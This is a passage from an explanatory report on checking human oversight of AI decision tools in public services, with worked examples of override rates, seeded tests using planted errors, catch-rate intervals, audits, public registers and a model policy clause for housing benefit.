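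Having two people review each case roughly doubles the staff time, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that experiments have had mixed results on whether it helps people find rare targets. Each reviewer may also assume that the other is being careful. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk between two designated overseers when they tried their oversight documentation template on a hiring system. It makes sense to reserve second reviewers for severe outcomes, such as an eviction or a large debt, and to give each reviewer a defined task.

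Appeals catch some errors that every reviewer missed, if the officer hearing the appeal did not make the first decision and has no reason to defend it. The agency has to pay for these officers and, if it keeps paying benefits during the appeal, may not recover some of that money. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by how many people use it, because people may not know about it or may fear the consequences of complaining. It recommends also measuring how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether the same faults recur.

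### Why counting overrides proves little

An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about how independently the officers judged. The rate could be this high whether careful officers were using an accurate system or inattentive officers were using a poor one.

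If two benefits offices each review 5,000 recommendations a month and correctly override 50 of them, both report an override rate of 1%. But if the software made 55 errors in the first office and 500 in the second, reviewers caught 91% of the errors in the first and 10% in the second.

A high override rate isn't reassuring either, as the earlier example of random overrides showed. If a system needs frequent correction to avoid harm, the EDPS checklist advises against putting it into service until its makers have fixed it. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), on measuring how companies use AI, separates the override rate from override accuracy, the share of overrides that were right. Override accuracy would not distinguish the two offices either, because every override in both was right. The paper adds that many systems don't link a person's later action to the AI output that prompted it, so an agency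 may be unable to calculate either figure from its records. To learn how many errors reviewers miss, an agency needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

In a seeded test, testers place prepared errors among reviewers' ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites two American examples of such tests already used in other high-risk sectors. Airport security projects fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

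Suppose an agency plants 200 wrong recommendations to stop housing benefit and its reviewers catch 120. The catch rate, p, is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. Because another 200 errors would give a slightly different result, the agency should also report a 95% interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/200) = 0.60 ± 0.07

With 200 planted errors, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. With only 50 planted errors and 30 catches, it would run from 46% to 74%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre review from a fairly good one. The calculation also treats each error as independent. If three reviewers handled all 200, the result is much weaker evidence of how well their colleagues catch errors.

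The average catch rate can hide a much lower rate for one group. For example, reviewers might catch 12 of the 40 planted errors that concern self-employed claimants (30%) but 68% of the rest. The agency should therefore plant enough errors for each group it is worried about to measure that group's catch rate.

Testers must also measure false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 200 errors. An independent panel could re-examine 800 ordinary files chosen at random. If the software errs in 4% of cases, the panel would find about 32 genuine errors and 768 correct outputs. If the reviewers had wrongly overturned eight of the correct outputs, or about 1%, review would reduce the errors in 10,000 cases from 400 to about 260, by the formula given earlier.

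An agency can use the 32 genuine errors to check the test itself. If the reviewers caught only ten of them, the planted errors were probably too easy, and review would leave about 375 errors instead of 260. To rely on genuine errors alone, the agency would have to re-examine about 5,000 files to find 200 errors, which would take 833 hours at ten minutes a file. The 200 planted files take reviewers 33 hours and the 800 files take the panel 133, not counting the work of preparing realistic errors.

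The misses are more useful than the score if someone finds out why they happened. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether overseers have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and can act on it. If the payslip was missing from the file, the agency needs to change what the screen shows. If the payslip was there but nobody opened it, the caseload may be too high. If reviewers misread it, they need training. If a reviewer rejected the recommendation but a supervisor reinstated it, the reviewer lacks the authority to make the rejection stand. The test should therefore record whether a wrong decision would have taken effect, as well as whether somebody clicked "reject".

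### The ethics and limits of planted errors

The EDPS checklist allows planted anomalies only if they neither harm individuals nor impair the reviewers' performance. Altering the system's recommendation for a real claimant would be the most realistic test, but it risks stopping payments to someone who needs them. A benefits office can instead use invented claimants or altered copies of closed files with the personal details removed, and block the system from sending letters or changing payments in those cases. A hospital can use old scans with known outcomes. It should never show a doctor a false result for a patient who is waiting for treatment, and test files should not delay urgent ones.

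Testing should also be fair to reviewers. Managers should tell them that tests take place, though not which files are tests. They should also reveal each planted error soon after the decision, or reviewers may conclude that the software is worse than it is and start rejecting good advice. Many European airports retrain screeners who score too low and require them to pass a test before returning to work. This is reasonable if the screener had a fair chance of spotting the weapon, but disciplining a caseworker who missed an error with only two minutes and no payslips would repeat the misplaced blame that Elish described. Team-wide results are usually enough to reveal faults in the oversight arrangement.

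Realistic test cases are hard to create. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a study in which 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 images with planted threats. About 34% of these images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners there caught 88% of planted threats on average, but some may have noticed that an image was fake rather than recognised the threat. A benefits officer could similarly learn to identify invented claimants because they never telephone. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate everyday performance.

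Planting many errors at once also distorts the result, because people are better at finding things that are common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when about 2% of images contained one than when half did. An office with 5,000 files a month and a 4% error rate could plant 50 errors a month for four months, raising the share of files with errors only to about 5%.

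Planted errors may also improve the review. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. But in a further experiment with two possible targets, detection improved mainly for the target that appeared more often in the added displays. Reviewers who repeatedly see planted errors about job changes may therefore get better at catching those without getting better at noticing a misread medical report. Testers should vary the errors and draw new ones from successful appeals.

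Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives fairness as an example, because its definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. For a hardship payment, testers could plant clear factual errors and have a panel discuss the cases that call for judgement. Planting errors cannot reveal that the rule itself is unlawful, as Robodebt's was.

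### Checks from outside the agency

An agency that tests its own reviewers has an interest in a good result. Regulators could inspect its arrangements with a checklist, which is cheap but may confirm only that a stop button and a training course exist. Langer and colleagues recommend combining checklists with empirical tests, since tests need time and specialists. They warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. They also find it unclear how often to repeat a test. Repeating it after every major software update would be sensible, because reviewers may have learned to look for faults that the new version no longer has.

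Public registers of government algorithms allow outsiders to ask for such evidence. A useful entry would state what the software does, which decisions it affects, what the reviewer can see and change, the latest test results and how to appeal. Writing an entry takes little work, but agencies often don't do it. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2024 that central government bodies had entered only about 5% of their 433 AI systems in the country's public register. Agencies therefore need a legal duty to register their systems, and someone needs to check the register against purchasing records.

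Incident reports reveal failures that testers did not think to include in their tests. The EU's AI Act will require reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, and Dennstädt and colleagues list this among the duties that hospitals must prepare for. Near misses, such as the wrong care summary that a British social worker caught, would not normally count as serious incidents, so agencies need their own channel for reporting them. The EDPS checklist includes analysing the root causes of each failure instead of looking for someone to blame. The number of reports does not measure safety, because it also rises when staff become more willing to report.

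State auditors have the independence and access to check all of this. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), published by EUROSAI, the organisation of Europe's state audit offices, examines how well prepared 12 countries' governments were for AI. Auditors in each country worked from a common list of more than 92 questions on nine topics between May 2024 and December 2025, though not every office could answer every question.

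All 12 countries reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Ethical commitments often remained principles, without consistent assurance that anyone could test. Governments did not consistently build evaluation into their AI projects, and their performance indicators often focused on efficiency. If a government measures only how fast a project clears cases, a 20-second review would count as an improvement on a ten-minute one. Fewer than half of the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has paid for reviewers' time.

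EUROSAI recommends defined accountability, traceable decisions, checks before deployment where appropriate, and a minimum standard for reporting on projects. The audit assessed preparedness, so it does not show how many errors reviewers catch in any of the 12 countries. Audit offices could measure this by running their own seeded tests or re-examining a random sample of an agency's files. All the countries reported a shortage of AI experts, but re-examining benefit files mainly requires people who know the benefit rules.

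### What a strategy clause would specify

A sentence such as "humans will oversee AI in public services" is too vague for an auditor to check. The table shows what a usable clause could specify for housing benefit, with figures from the examples above.

| Element | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Every refusal, reduction, suspension or debt that follows an AI recommendation or flag |
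| Responsible office | The head of the benefits agency answers for the review, and a named regulator can suspend the software |
| Reviewer's powers | To see the full file and the reasons for the flag, reject the recommendation without a supervisor's consent, and pause the system without reprisal |
| Staffing | A separate budget for review and at most 33 files a shift, with payments continuing while a file waits |
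| Test method | Each year and after major updates, 200 planted errors and 800 randomly chosen files, under the control of someone outside the agency |
| Publication | Catch rates, false alarms and intervals, overall and by group, in the public register within three months |
| Redress | Appeal to an officer who did not make the decision, and a search for other claimants affected by the same fault |

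The clause also needs a pass mark and a consequence for missing it. Suppose the government requires reviewers to catch at least half of the planted errors and judges them by the lower end of the interval. The agency in the worked example would pass, because its lower end is 53%. With the same catch rate but only 50 planted errors, the lower end would be 46% and the agency would fail, so agencies would have a reason to run tests large enough to be informative. After a failure, the software could still be allowed to approve claims, but not to recommend refusals until the agency passed a new test. Half is arbitrary, and ministers should set the pass mark according to how much harm a missed error does.

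A national strategy covers many services, so it should not impose ten minutes a file on all of them. It could require each ministry to publish its own version of the table by a fixed date and budget for the staffing. Most strategies have no legal force, so legislation also needs to establish the powers, the appeal and the duty to publish, and purchasing contracts need to require the supplier to show reasons and support the tests.

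Testing would add little to the time spent on reviews. An office that reviews 3,600 refusals a month at ten minutes each spends 7,200 hours a year on them. The yearly test would add about 170 hours, plus the time to prepare the planted files.
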